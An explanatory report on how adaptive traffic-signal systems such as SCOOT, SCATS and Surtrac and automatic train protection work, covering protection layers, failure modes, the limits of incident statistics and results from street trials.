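# Adaptive traffic signals and automatic train control: what decades of closed-loop operation show about rule-based and learned control

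## Closed loops, protection layers and how to read an incident record

Adaptive traffic signals are traffic lights that use detectors to measure traffic and adjust their timings to it. Automatic train control systems keep trains apart, hold them to speed limits and, on some lines, drive them. City engineers began coordinating groups of lights by computer in the 1960s, and two adaptive systems still in wide use, SCATS from Sydney and SCOOT from Britain, date from the late 1970s and early 1980s, according to *Urban Traffic Control*, a guide from PIARC, the World Road Association. Such systems change physical infrastructure from moment to moment without anyone approving each change. Researchers now want to put machine learning in the same position, so the history of these systems is an obvious place to look for evidence. How far that evidence applies to machine learning depends on a few distinctions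 that are often unclear in official statistics.

### A junction and a train

Traffic engineers divide a signal's cycle into phases, each giving green to some streams of traffic while the others wait. According to PIARC's *Traffic Control*, a plain crossroads may need only two phases, north–south and east–west, while a busy one with heavy turning traffic may need eight. The oldest form of computer control bases green times on past traffic counts and changes them by the clock, so the five o'clock plan runs at five o'clock even if a road closure has emptied the street. This is called open-loop control because conditions on the street don't affect the timings.

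A closed-loop controller measures a system and uses the measurements to choose its next action, without a person approving each one. MOVA, a British controller for individual junctions, is an example. While one approach has green, its algorithm weighs the traffic on all the approaches and calculates whether a longer green would help. If so, MOVA extends the green and repeats the calculation until a longer green would no longer help, then changes the phase. The extra green clears part of a queue, so the detectors register a shorter queue, and MOVA uses that reading in its next calculation.

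The control loop on a train has the same structure. Under the European Train Control System (ETCS), equipment on board receives a movement authority, which is permission to run as far as a stated point, together with the speeds allowed on the way. It continuously compares the train's measured speed with those limits and brakes if the train is going too fast. This function is called automatic train protection (ATP). *Command, Control and Signalling* (2025), published by Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, describes a driver who may keep most of the controls while the system enforces braking to keep trains safely spaced. Automatic train operation (ATO) also drives the train, within the limits that ATP sets.

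People set up and maintain both loops but take no part in each control cycle. At the junction, they choose the order of the phases, the shortest and longest greens and the goal of the calculation, and they maintain the detectors. They can also override the result. California's signal standard, Caltrans' *Flashing Operation of Traffic Control Signals* (2026), requires a manual switch that puts the junction into flashing mode. On the railway, people set speed limits, test and repair equipment, and supply the weight, length and braking capability that ATP needs for each train. The Office of Rail and Road warns that if someone overstates the braking capability, ATP can no longer supervise speeds and stopping points safely. Understating it makes the train brake early and reduces the line's capacity. Because such a mistake is in the settings, it affects every calculation until somebody corrects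 it, and nobody gets a chance to catch it at the moment of action.

### Fixed rules, optimisers and learned policies

"AI" can refer to at least three different kinds of controller at a junction. The simplest follows a fixed rule, such as holding the green while cars keep arriving less than three seconds apart, up to forty seconds.

In online optimisation, engineers write a model of how queues grow and clear, and a score to minimise. The computer then searches for the timings with the lowest score, which can be timings that no engineer wrote down. In SCOOT, the score is typically the sum of average queue length and number of stops across the network.

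A learned policy, by contrast, comes from reinforcement learning. Engineers choose a reward, such as less waiting, and a program tries out timings, usually in a simulator, and adjusts itself until the reward is high. The result is often a neural network, a large set of numbers that turns detector readings into signal changes through steps that nobody wrote.

Fixed rules and online optimisation both count as rule-based control because engineers wrote the whole decision procedure. When an optimiser picks a strange timing, an engineer can rerun the calculation and find the assumption or faulty detector behind it. An engineer can rerun a learned controller too, but will find only the network's numbers, with no written reason to inspect. Some optimisers use short-term traffic forecasts, and if the forecasting part learned from data, the system is a hybrid with one learned component inside a rule-based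 frame.

European law divides the field differently. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) clearly include reinforcement learning and exclude rules that people alone define for automatic execution. Optimisation can fall on either side. The Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques, but it excludes classical heuristics and systems that speed up or approximate established optimisation methods, and it treats many years of consolidated use as a sign that a system falls outside the definition. A lawyer could probably argue SCOOT's case either way, and the guidelines are not binding. Neither a headline about AI traffic lights nor a legal classification establishes which controller is on the street, and without knowing that, nobody can count its record as evidence about learning.

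### Optimisation and protection

All three controllers belong to the optimisation layer, which chooses timings, speeds or routes to improve performance. A separate protection layer blocks dangerous outputs regardless of the optimisation layer's commands.

At an American junction, the core of the protection layer is the conflict monitor, a circuit that checks the signals for combinations that must never occur, such as green for two crossing streams. When it detects one, it switches the junction to flashing lights, which is the safe state. California requires a flasher independent of the controller, and the flashing must continue even if a technician removes the controller, the monitor or both. In Texas, the signals should flash red on every approach after a malfunction, according to the state transport department's guidance, *Flashing Operation*.

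Railways protect trains with interlocking, the logic that stops anyone from setting conflicting routes, and with ATP. London Underground also used a much cruder device, a train-stop at the signal that struck a lever on a passing train and set off its brakes. ATO belongs to the optimisation layer. The Office of Rail and Road notes that operators typically configure it to brake harder and later to fit more trains onto a line with many stops. They can do this because ATP can intervene, though slippery rails cause problems for both ATO and ATP.

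If a city has gone thirty years without a collision between two streams that both had green, its conflict monitors may be much of the reason. A learned optimiser behind the same monitors would keep that protection, but it would have none against harms the monitors don't check for, such as drivers losing patience and going through a long red on a side road.

Regulators have not settled how much weight to give the split. The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI, published on 19 May 2026 according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), include worked examples. The Commission finds that an AI system that optimises an electricity grid by forecasting demand has no direct safety function, because "core safety functions are handled separately". It finds that a system that monitors traffic and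 adjusts the lights has a direct impact on road safety, but does not mention whether a conflict monitor backs it up. A signal engineer might reasonably object that the grid argument also applies at the junction, at least for conflicting greens.

### Failing right and failing wrong

Many railways detect trains with a track circuit, a small current in the rails that a train's wheels short-circuit. If the equipment breaks, the signal may turn red with no train in the section. This is a right-side failure, a fault that leads to the safe state. If rust or dirt insulates the wheels from the rail, the circuit can fail to detect the train, and the signal behind it may clear for the next one. This is a wrong-side failure, which Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines in its entry *wrong-side failure* (2017) as a failure of signalling equipment that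 leaves traffic less restricted than is appropriate. Rail Engineer's *Signalling failures* gives both examples as everyday faults.

Right-side failures can still contribute to hazards, although the companion entry, Electropedia's *right-side failure* (2017), describes a failure that "cannot result in any hazard to the safety of railway traffic". *Train operations*, from the British rail industry's safety body RSSB, mentions a cluster of staff reports in 2023/24 about faulty magnets in the system that sounds warnings in the driver's cab. The faults counted as right-side, but some had lasted for months, and staff were concerned that drivers were getting used to warnings with no danger behind them. Getting a stopped railway moving again also carries risk, because degraded operation, which means running trains by fallback procedures while equipment is out of use, has few engineering controls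 and relies on people following the process and communicating well.

Whether a failure is right-side or wrong-side also depends on what people do when a signal is absent. Road drivers take an unlit level crossing as permission to go, and Australia's rail regulator, ONRSR, treats the total failure of a crossing's warning lights or booms as wrong-side in its *Notifiable Occurrence Reporting Requirements* (2022).

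Protection also depends on its parts failing separately, but sometimes one fault affects several of them. On an October evening in 2017, a signalling computer for the Cambrian Coast line in Wales restarted and did not upload the temporary speed restrictions. The next morning four trains ran without them, and one approached a level crossing at 80 km/h where the restriction was 30 km/h. No accident followed. The designer had intended signallers to catch such an error by checking a display. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch found in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019) that a single point of failure affected both the upload and the display, which showed the restrictions as loaded.

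Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several parts that were meant to fail independently. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two checks fails once in a thousand uses. If they fail independently, both fail together once in a million uses. If one in ten of each check's failures comes from a fault that disables both, they fail together about once in ten thousand uses, a hundred times as often.

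### What an incident record leaves out

Reporting rules focus on wrong-side failures. Australian operators must telephone ONRSR immediately about an actual or suspected wrong-side failure, but a safety-critical system that "has failed to a safe state" is on the list of things not to report. In Britain, the *Dangerous Occurrences* rules for railways and similar systems in *The Reporting of Injuries, Diseases and Dangerous Occurrences Regulations 2013* (2013) cover signalling failures that could pose a significant risk to the safe passage of trains. The same clause excludes failures of traffic lights that control road vehicles, so a count of those must come from another source.

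This makes sense as a way to direct scarce investigators, but it makes a protection layer harder to judge. Every failure to the safe state is a case in which the protection worked, and with those cases missing, nobody can calculate what share of faults it caught.

Dangerous failures also go unrecorded. The Office of Rail and Road says that at many older signal boxes, noticing that a track circuit has stopped detecting a train may depend on a signaller looking at the right part of a panel at the right time. Newer equipment can raise an alert automatically, so a modern system may record more failures than an old one even when it has fewer. RSSB thinks speeding is also likely to be significantly under-reported, because automatic detection does not cover the whole network.

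Incident counts also need to be compared with exposure, the amount of activity in which a failure could have occurred. RSSB reports that empty passenger trains account for about 4% of trains in Britain but 18% of signals passed at danger over 20 years. Per train, that is roughly five times the rate of all other trains. But empty trains also meet more red signals, so the gap per red signal approached must be smaller. These percentages alone don't show by how much. The British rail industry has a tool for estimating how often trains approach each signal at red. Most published incident counts for trains or traffic lights don't come with a comparable estimate of exposure.

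A minister's answer in *Signal failures* (Hansard, the record of the British Parliament) shows how a bare count can mislead. Britain's railway inspectorate began recording wrong-side failures only in 1990, after the inquiry into the 1988 Clapham Junction collision. British Rail reported 1,298 in 1990 and 698 in 1991–92, a fall of 46%, which the minister credited largely to a quality campaign. However, 847 of the first total and 277 of the second involved position light signals, mostly in yards and sidings where trains move slowly. Without those, the count fell from 451 to about 420, or about 7%. The failures that led to reportable accidents rose from one to five, but these numbers are too small to support any trend.

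Comparisons of whole systems have the same problem. A signalling installation on a quiet branch line and one on a crowded metro differ in age, traffic and maintenance, and any of these, rather than the controller, may explain a difference in their failure counts.

Accident investigations have a different limit. RAIB's *Wrong side failures of signalling* (2023) provides excellent evidence of how protection fails, but almost none of how often it does. It traces failures to leftover wiring, skipped tests and weak software assurance. However, the investigators chose issues that had recurred, remained unresolved or could contribute to a fatal accident, and they state that they do not set out to quantify the risk.

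For learned controllers the shortage is more basic, since they have so little operating time. A statistical rule of thumb puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n per hour after n hours with no failures. If a learned controller ran 100 junctions for a year without a dangerous failure, it would accumulate 876,000 junction-hours, but that record would still be compatible with about 300 dangerous failures a year across 10,000 junctions. The calculation also assumes independent failures at a constant rate, but 100 copies of the same software could all meet the same unfamiliar situation on the same day.

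No single kind of evidence gets around all these problems. Each kind supports some conclusions and is weak on others:

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Design documents | How engineers meant a system to work, and which limits bind it | Whether the installed system works that way |
| Street trials | Changes in delay or stops at particular junctions, against the previous control | Rare dangers, and results in other cities |
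| Outage reports | That a failure happened, how far it spread and what state followed | How often such failures happen |
| Security tests | What an attacker with a given kind of access can do | How likely an attack is |
| Accident investigations | The causes of one event, often in great detail | The rate of similar events |
| Before-and-after statistics | Whether harm fell after a change | Whether the change was the reason |
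| Certification arguments | What designers claimed about safety and why assessors accepted it | Whether the claims hold in service |
| Simulations | How a controller performs in modelled traffic, including cases too dangerous to stage | Anything missing from the model |

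## How SCOOT, SCATS and Surtrac set traffic lights

SCOOT, SCATS and Surtrac all set green times from traffic measurements, but by different methods. SCOOT predicts queues from detectors far up the road. SCATS measures how well traffic used the last green, and Surtrac, a newer system from Pittsburgh, schedules approaching groups of cars. Engineers wrote all three procedures and published enough detail for a reader to work through the main decisions by hand.

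### Cycle, split, offset and saturation

A cycle is the time a junction takes to run through all its phases once. The split is the share of the cycle for which each phase is green. The offset is the point in the cycle when a junction's green begins, measured against a clock it shares with its neighbours.

Offsets are hard to choose because the best offset depends on the cycle length. Suppose junctions A and B are 30 seconds' drive apart on a two-way street, and both give the street 45 seconds of green in a 90-second cycle. If B turns green 30 seconds after A, the first cars released from A reach B just as it turns green. But cars that leave B as it turns green reach A 60 seconds into A's cycle, 15 seconds after its green ended. With a 60-second cycle, they would reach A just as it turned green again. In a grid of streets, each junction also has several neighbours, and an offset that suits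 one may not suit another.

Degree of saturation measures how close an approach is to its capacity. *SCOOT* (Hunt, Robertson and colleagues, 1981), the report that set out the British system, defines it as the average flow divided by the greatest flow the approach can pass. A queue moving off might pass one car every two seconds in each lane, or 1,800 per hour of green. If a lane has green for half the cycle, it can pass 900 cars an hour, so 720 arrivals an hour give a degree of saturation of 80%. The report recommends staying at or below 90%, because serious congestion becomes likely as the figure nears 100%.

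### SCOOT: one plan that keeps changing

Britain's Transport and Road Research Laboratory, now TRL, began work on SCOOT in 1973 with engineers from the signal companies Ferranti, GEC and Plessey. The Department for Transport's leaflet *The "SCOOT" Urban Traffic Control System* (1999) describes two earlier generations of responsive control. The first chose signal-timing plans from a library according to measured traffic, and the second calculated new plans from current counts. Both changed plans so often that they disrupted traffic, and neither worked as well as changing plans at set times of day.

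Hunt and colleagues explain that switching from one plan to another increases delay for two cycles or more, so a new plan has to run for at least ten or fifteen minutes to make up for that delay. The computer must therefore predict traffic that far ahead, but random variation from minute to minute hides the trend. SCOOT avoids this problem by making small changes to a single set of timings, thousands of times an hour, instead of switching plans.

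SCOOT's detectors are usually wire loops in the road at the upstream end of each street, ideally just past the previous junction. The computer stores their readings as a cyclic flow profile, a histogram of how traffic varies over one signal cycle. It blends new readings with old ones so that a single odd cycle doesn't distort the profile. Streets with the same volume of traffic can have very different profiles. If most cars arrive in a dense group, called a platoon, a well-chosen offset can let the whole group through on green. Coordination makes little difference when cars arrive evenly throughout the cycle.

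SCOOT uses the profile to predict the queue at the stop line. Engineers enter the usual driving time from the detector to the stop line, say 20 seconds, and the model calculates that each car will arrive 20 seconds after it crosses the detector, with some allowance for differences in speed. Cars that arrive on red join the queue. On green, the queue leaves from the front at a rate the engineers have set, while new cars join at the back. If 12 cars are waiting, and one leaves every two seconds while another arrives every four, the queue takes 48 seconds to clear, twice as long as it would without new arrivals.

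SCOOT's queue prediction can be wrong because some drivers park or turn off before reaching the lights, so the system checks it against other evidence. For example, if stationary cars cover the upstream detector while the model predicts a short queue, the model has probably undercounted. Engineers also compare predicted queues with real ones on the street when they install the system.

SCOOT uses the predicted queues to calculate a performance index, which it tries to minimise. Engineers choose how much stops count in the index, and can add a weight for the time that stationary traffic spends over the detectors, a sign that a queue may soon block the junction behind it. Three optimisers then adjust the timings. The step sizes below come from the Department for Transport's leaflet.

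| Optimiser | When it runs | Choices | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | Just before each change of phase | Change 1 to 4 seconds earlier, on schedule, or 1 to 4 seconds later | Lowest saturation on the junction's busiest approach |
| Offset | Once per cycle at each junction | Move the whole junction's timings 4 seconds earlier, leave them, or move them 4 seconds later | Lowest performance index on adjoining streets |
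| Cycle | Every 5 minutes, or every 2½ when cycle times are rising rapidly | Lengthen or shorten by 4, 8 or 16 seconds, or no change | About 90% saturation at the area's busiest junction |

Hunt and colleagues give the example of a network of 50 junctions, each with three phases and a 90-second cycle. At 40 cycles an hour, the split optimiser makes 50 × 3 × 40 = 6,000 decisions an hour, or 100 a minute. In their experience, about two-thirds of decisions were "no alteration", and the rest were divided roughly equally between earlier and later. That leaves about 2,000 changes an hour, far more than an operator could sensibly approve one by one.

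Most of each split change applies only to the current cycle. A smaller part goes into the stored timings, so the plan follows lasting trends in traffic rather than every short burst.

The offset optimiser works on a small area at a time, comparing the streets immediately around one junction. The Glasgow research showed that it finds the best offset for each area and stays near it. Hunt and colleagues thought this probably brought the whole network close to its best too, but they could not be certain.

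Every change of phase wastes a few seconds, so longer cycles let more traffic through but also make reds longer. SCOOT's cycle optimiser may lengthen a cycle even when no junction is short of capacity. In one example from the 1981 report, a 64-second cycle gives an area ample capacity, but raising it to 80 seconds lets two-thirds of the junctions run two 40-second cycles in that time, which can reduce total delay.

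Small steps also make SCOOT less sensitive to faulty detectors, according to Hunt and colleagues. Each timing results from many small changes, so a few poor decisions have little effect, and the software usually identifies a faulty detector and ignores it before the timings go seriously wrong. A system that calculates a whole plan from bad readings has to run that plan for several minutes. If the computer misses a decision, the stored timings stay as they were.

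This is a good argument when a fault is brief or obvious, but it is weaker when a detector misreads traffic slightly for hours, because small errors in the same direction add up. At 4 seconds per 90-second cycle, an offset could drift 44 seconds, almost half a cycle, in under 17 minutes. The step limit gives the fault check time to work, but someone still has to make sure the check catches subtle faults. Version 3.1, released in 1996, added the option of replacing a faulty detector's data with historical data.

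### SCATS: measuring the last green

The New South Wales Department of Main Roads developed SCATS in the mid-1970s. The system was trialled in Melbourne in 1978 and adopted across Victoria in 1980, according to Transport Victoria's *SCATS*. Dublin installed SCATS in 1989. Much of the detail below comes from *A Review of SCATS Operation and Deployment in Dublin* by McCann, an engineer at the city council.

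SCATS detectors are normally at the stop line, where they register cars leaving. They give little warning of an approaching platoon, but they show how much of the last green the traffic used. South Africa's signals manual, SARTSM's *Area Traffic Control* (2012), describes the SCATS degree of saturation as used green divided by available green.

SCATS calculates the used green from the gaps between cars. Even a tightly packed queue leaves the detector empty for a moment after each car. SCATS records the average length of these gaps when the lane is carrying its maximum flow, and any gap time beyond that counts as wasted green. With *g* for the green time, *n* for the number of cars, *T* for the total time in gaps and *t* for the average gap at maximum flow, the formula is:

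DS = [*g* − (*T* − *n* × *t*)] / *g*

Suppose 18 cars cross during a 40-second green, the detector is empty for a total of 22 seconds, and the gap at maximum flow is 1 second. The cars needed 18 seconds of gaps, so 4 seconds were wasted, and the degree of saturation is (40 − 4) / 40, or 90%. If only 10 cars cross and the detector is empty for 30 seconds, the degree of saturation is 50%. It can exceed 100% when cars follow each other more closely than they did at maximum flow. One Dublin junction in McCann's paper reached 101%.

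Nobody has to enter the gap *t* when setting up a site, because SCATS calculates the maximum flow for each lane from its own measurements and updates it. This is a modest kind of fitting to data, and it does not always work. *Use of SCATS MF to Calibrate SIDRA Saturation Flow* (Nash, Akçelik and colleagues, 2023) examined the stored maximum flows in three Melbourne regions. For 38% of the detectors that SCATS uses for area-wide decisions, an engineer had typed in the value, SCATS had substituted an artificial one because traffic never met its criteria, or an alarm marked the value as unreliable. Even where the fitting works, it only supplies numbers for a formula that engineers wrote, so SCATS is still a rule-based controller.

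Control happens at two levels. At the strategic level, regional computers, each able to handle up to 250 junctions, set the cycle, splits and offsets for small groups of junctions. At the tactical level, the roadside controller ends a green early if traffic thins out and skips a phase if nobody is waiting for it.

McCann works through an example of how SCATS chooses splits. Phase A has 56% of the cycle and is 82% saturated, while phase B has 44% and is 70% saturated. SCATS estimates the saturation that would result from different shifts of up to 3% of the cycle in either direction. Giving A another 3% lowers its saturation to 82 × 56/59, about 78%, and raises B's to 70 × 44/41, about 75%. This option leaves the busier phase least saturated, so SCATS adopts it for the next cycle.

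SCATS sets the cycle time from saturation, using a line that engineers draw. At one group of Dublin junctions, the line gives 100 seconds at 88% saturation and 120 seconds at 96%, so it gives 105 seconds at 90%. SCATS then moderates the result using recent demand. The council usually lets only main-road traffic lengthen the cycle, however busy the side streets get.

Engineers' influence is clearest in how offsets are set. SCOOT calculates offsets as traffic changes, but SCATS selects them by weighted vote from sets that people have entered. In McCann's example, detectors measure 1,250 vehicles an hour heading into the city and 810 heading out. The inbound plan has a weight of 100 for inbound traffic and none for outbound, so it scores 125,000. It beats a balanced plan, which has a weight of 56 for both directions and scores 115,360. If an engineer had entered 61 instead of 56, the balanced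 plan would have won with 125,660. The result depends on measured traffic, but also on weights that reflect a policy choice about which drivers to favour.

### Surtrac: a timetable for platoons

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University put Surtrac into continuous operation at nine junctions in Pittsburgh's East Liberty district in June 2012. A small computer in the cabinet at each junction plans the timings for that junction alone and exchanges messages with its neighbours, without a central computer choosing timings.

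*Smart Urban Signal Networks*, by Smith, Barlow and colleagues, describes Surtrac's method as scheduling jobs on a single machine. Detectors supply an expected arrival and departure time for each approaching vehicle. The software groups nearby vehicles into clusters, which are either queues or moving platoons, and treats each cluster as a job that needs the junction for a certain time. It then looks for the job order with the least total delay. In the pilot, it looked 120 seconds ahead and could make a new schedule as often as once a second, so usually only the beginning of each schedule took effect.

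A small example shows what the software compares. Ten cars on a main road and four on a side street are about to reach a junction at the same moment. Each car takes two seconds to pass through, changing the lights takes five seconds, and either road can get a green light immediately.

If the main road goes first, its ten cars pass without delay in 20 seconds. The lights take another five seconds to change, so each of the four side-street cars waits 25 seconds, for a total delay of 100 vehicle-seconds. If the side street goes first, its cars take eight seconds to pass and the lights take five to change, so each of the ten main-road cars waits 13 seconds. That total is 130 vehicle-seconds, so the main road should go first.

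If the main-road platoon arrives six seconds later, it becomes better to serve the side street first. The ten main-road cars then wait seven seconds each, and the total falls to 70 seconds. Holding the junction for the main road would keep the four side-street cars waiting 31 seconds each, for a total of 124. Because such a small change in arrival time can reverse the better order, Surtrac replans often and depends heavily on good detection.

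The number of possible orders grows very quickly as platoons are added. Ten platoons on each of two roads can pass in 184,756 different orders, even though none may overtake another on its own road. Surtrac uses dynamic programming to avoid checking them all. Whenever two partial schedules have served the same platoons and ended on the same phase, it keeps only the one with less delay. By the formula in the paper, this takes at most 484 steps for the two roads.

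Surtrac treats each cluster as a unit that must not be interrupted, so it rules out stopping a long platoon halfway to let two cars out of a side street, even if that would be quicker overall. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this simplification can make the method miss the best solution and that nobody can say definitively by how much.

Each junction also uses its schedule and recent turning proportions to forecast the traffic it will send down each road, and passes the forecast to the next junction. That junction combines the forecast with its own detector readings, so it can plan for cars it hasn't detected yet. The forecast assumes that the upstream junction will keep to its schedule. When junctions are very close together, small inconsistencies can make their schedules swing back and forth. The designers added a mechanism to deal with this, and another to stop queues from backing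 up into the previous junction.

Surtrac can fairly be called AI because it comes from automated planning, a long-established branch of the field. But the scheduler in the Pittsburgh pilot did not learn its decision procedure, though it did estimate some inputs from recent traffic. For example, if the upstream detectors counted 90 cars for every 100 that crossed the stop line, the software divided later upstream counts by 0.9 to account for the missed cars. Engineers chose that correction and the goal of minimising delay. Smith and colleagues had considered reinforcement learning but thought it too slow to converge and hard to use in real time where traffic changes often.

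### What the optimiser cannot change

Whichever system chooses the timings, a roadside controller operates the lights and applies its own limits. The minimum green is the shortest time a green can last, set so that drivers can react and move off. The clearance time, a yellow and usually a short red on all approaches, lets people already in the junction leave it. Pedestrian phases have their own clearance times.

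In Dublin, the central SCATS system sets all timings except those for safety. In Pittsburgh, the signal controller kept enforcing minimum and maximum phase lengths and the transitions between phases while Surtrac allocated the green time. SCOOT's calculations treat minimum greens as constraints, and engineers set a minimum cycle length, typically 30 or 40 seconds, that takes pedestrian crossing times into account. If a faulty optimiser sent a command to change phase every second at a junction with a 7-second minimum green and 5 seconds of clearance, the lights would change every 12 seconds. Traffic would flow very badly, but each green would still end safely.

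Some of these limits are easier to change than others. When the Carnegie Mellon team activated Surtrac, the software lengthened the maximum phases in the controller so that the scheduler could hold a green for longer. It stored the new settings in a separate part of the controller's memory so that the junction could easily return to the old ones. This was reasonable, but the maximum phase also keeps drivers on a side street from waiting indefinitely. Anyone assessing a new optimiser should therefore ask which limits its installers changed.

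Minimum greens and clearance times depend on the controller working properly, but the conflict monitor works independently of it. The monitor measures the voltages on the wires to the signal lamps, so it checks what drivers are shown, whichever software set the signals. If two conflicting greens stay on together for more than a fraction of a second, American equipment switches the signals to flashing, while British equipment generally turns them off.

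The monitor relies on a table of which movements may run together. A junction with eight movements has 28 pairs, and an engineer has to mark each one as allowed or forbidden. If the table wrongly allows a dangerous pair, the monitor will allow it every time. Many newer American monitors also detect a yellow light that is missing or too short.

### When the link or the detectors fail

If the central computer or a communication line goes down, the roadside controller can still run a normal sequence from a local plan, so most failures of an adaptive system don't require flashing lights. Drivers may notice only longer queues.

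McCann describes two fallback modes in Dublin. In Flexilink, each controller follows a stored timetable and uses its own clock to stay synchronised with its neighbours, without a cable link. In isolated mode, each controller responds to its own detectors within its own minimum and maximum green times and no longer coordinates with its neighbours. Operators can also configure SCATS so that when one junction falls back, the others in its group do too, which keeps the group on a single timetable.

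If a Surtrac junction loses contact with a neighbouring junction for less than about 20 seconds, it can keep using recent data. After that, it replaces the missing data with an average based on the flow at its own stop line. If the sensors or the network fail for longer, the junction can use default phase lengths that the scheduler calculated earlier. It can also use these defaults when a schedule arrives too late, which can happen because the scheduler may have less than half a second to calculate one.

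SCOOT can also run fixed-time plans, and engineers can switch its optimisers off one at a time. The Department for Transport estimates that fixed-time plans go out of date by about 3% a year. A city that relies on adaptive control has little daily reason to update its fallback plans, so they may be years old when it needs them.

### How widely cities use them

SCATS runs at more than 65,000 junctions in 218 cities and 33 countries, according to its *Who We Are*. *SCATS Management User Group (SMUG) 2026*, a presentation by Beachley (2026), the head of SCATS, gives slightly lower figures of 60,000 junctions, 216 cities and 31 countries. In the mid-2010s McCann gave 37,000 junctions but more than 250 cities, so people have evidently counted cities in different ways, and the number of junctions is the better guide to growth. SCOOT is used in over 350 towns and cities, according to TRL Software's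 *SCOOT®*, up from 170 in the Department for Transport's 1999 leaflet. Surtrac started far smaller, with a pilot at nine junctions in Pittsburgh, and Smith and colleagues were adding nine more when they wrote it up.

All these figures come from the organisations behind the systems, and they count installations, which may not adapt every setting all the time. In Dublin, operators commonly fix the cycle time along main routes at peak hours, and some sites run entirely on fixed plans because their detectors are missing or faulty. Multiplying 65,000 junctions by the hours in a year would therefore overstate how many hours of fully adaptive control SCATS provides.

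### What SCOOT 8AI adds

The newest version of SCOOT may bring learned components into this installed base. Norman (2025), in *TRL unveils world's first AI-powered urban traffic control system*, reported the launch of SCOOT 8AI on 24 September 2025. Its maker, TRL Software, says it forecasts traffic up to 30 minutes ahead, adjusts the signals automatically to prevent congestion, detects unusual events such as crashes up to 40% faster, and makes journeys shorter than current systems do. The system runs in the cloud, according to the company's brochure, *Intelligent urban traffic control for a multi-modal, connected future* (2026).

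Version 4 of SCOOT, released in 1997, could already use historical data to give early warning of the rush hour. But a 30-minute forecast departs from the original design, whose designers considered it an advantage that SCOOT did not have to predict average traffic even several minutes ahead. They may have been right given the methods of 1981 but wrong now, because modern forecasting has far more data to work with.

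TRL Software doesn't explain in its announcement or brochure what kind of model produces the forecasts or how they affect the signals. If they only feed the old optimisers, SCOOT 8AI is a hybrid, and a bad forecast can still move the timings only a few seconds at a time. If the forecasting software can impose larger changes directly, the 1981 argument about small steps no longer applies. TRL Software promises in the brochure that customers will have access to all the data SCOOT uses and generates. A city that buys the system could then compare the forecasts with the traffic that later arrived and see how much each forecast changed the signal timings.

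## Street trials and crash studies of adaptive signals

Engineers have tested adaptive signals on real streets since the 1970s, mostly by comparing journey times under the new and old systems. Travel times fell by a quarter in Pittsburgh, but delays grew on more than half of the measured approaches in an Illinois city. Results depend partly on the signal plan being replaced, since a neglected plan is much easier to improve on than a recently updated one. Crashes are harder to study than delays because they are rarer and their numbers vary a lot by chance.

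### SCOOT against fresh fixed-time plans

Hunt and colleagues tested SCOOT in central Glasgow and two parts of Coventry using floating cars, which are survey cars driven at the average speed of the traffic. Each control method ran for about ten working days. Four cars covered sixteen fixed routes in each of four periods a day, starting each route at a different time each day. The team weighted the results by traffic flow and, where the data allowed, corrected them for demand, because light traffic during its trial would make either method look better than it was.

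The trials also compared SCOOT with strong fixed-time plans. Engineers in both cities prepared these plans with an optimisation program called TRANSYT and adjusted them on the street where necessary. In Glasgow, observers first counted traffic at every junction in the area.

| Area | Signals | Change in journey time: morning peak | Off-peak | Evening peak | Estimated delay saving over the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
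| Central Glasgow | 40 | 1% longer (not significant) | 7% shorter | 6% shorter | 12% |
| Foleshill Road, Coventry | 9 | 5% shorter (not significant) | 4% shorter | 8% shorter | 27% |
| Spon End, Coventry | 13 | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change | 5%, after corrections |

The delay savings are larger than the journey-time savings because no signal system can shorten the time a car spends driving between lights. On Foleshill Road the lights were almost three times as far apart as in Glasgow, so delay was a smaller part of each journey.

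In Spon End, SCOOT reduced delay on many streets, but longer delays at two or three junctions cancelled out the gain. One of these junctions ran a separate phase for right turns in every cycle, although traffic needed it only in the morning peak, and journeys through the junction took about 15% longer. At another, the team had chosen one long cycle instead of two short ones, so pedestrians who pressed the button held up a main stream of traffic for longer, and evening journeys took 11% longer. The optimiser was working as designed, but people had chosen its settings badly. New settings reduced the 15% increase to about 2% and turned the 11% increase into a 3% reduction.

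Hunt and colleagues estimated an average delay saving of about 12% across all 62 signals. Weighting the three areas by their number of signals gives 12% if Spon End's saving is counted as zero and 13% if it is counted as 5%, so the corrections hardly change the average.

The choice of baseline affects the measured saving far more. In Leicester, engineers replaced six-year-old plans at 39 signals with new fixed-time plans and cut rush-hour journey times by about 16% without adaptive control. Suppose fresh plans cause 100 hours of delay and SCOOT causes 88. If the plans get worse by 3% a year, they cause about 112 hours after four years, and SCOOT's saving grows from 12% to 21% even though SCOOT hasn't improved. A city that never updates its plans can expect roughly the larger saving from SCOOT, but it could get much of that by updating the plans instead.

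London later obtained a similar result from computer modelling. According to ITS International, Transport for London wanted evidence for extending SCOOT to 600 more junctions and chose modelling, at about 15% of the cost of street trials. The modelling showed 12.84% less delay and 4.6% fewer stops. The magazine describes the modelling as validated, but 12.84% is more precise than a traffic model's accuracy allows. At one of the two modelled sites, the saving in delay ranged from 8% to 29% across scenarios. Hunt and colleagues had also used simulation heavily but still insisted on street surveys, because the full range of traffic behaviour is difficult to simulate.

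### Surtrac in Pittsburgh

Smith, Barlow and colleagues (2013), in *SURTRAC*, reported much larger gains from their nine-junction pilot, where travel time fell by 25.79% and waiting time by 40.64%. They drove the 12 busiest routes in March 2012 under the old signals and again in June under Surtrac. Both times, they drove each route three times in each of four periods of the day, with an extra run in a Friday rush hour.

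That is a small sample, and anything else that changed between March and June could have affected the results. Traffic was about 5% heavier in June, which if anything put Surtrac at a disadvantage. The old signals were also a weaker baseline than the one used for SCOOT. Eight junctions had coordinated plans from early 2011, but only for rush hours, in a district where redevelopment had drastically changed the traffic. The ninth ran a single plan with no coordination. Surtrac's best result, a 33% cut in travel time, came at midday, when none of the old signals had been coordinated.

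In the morning, afternoon and evening rush hours, four of the 12 routes got worse on at least one measure. Three of the four that got worse in the morning ran along the same street, and Smith and colleagues suspected that the old plan had favoured it.

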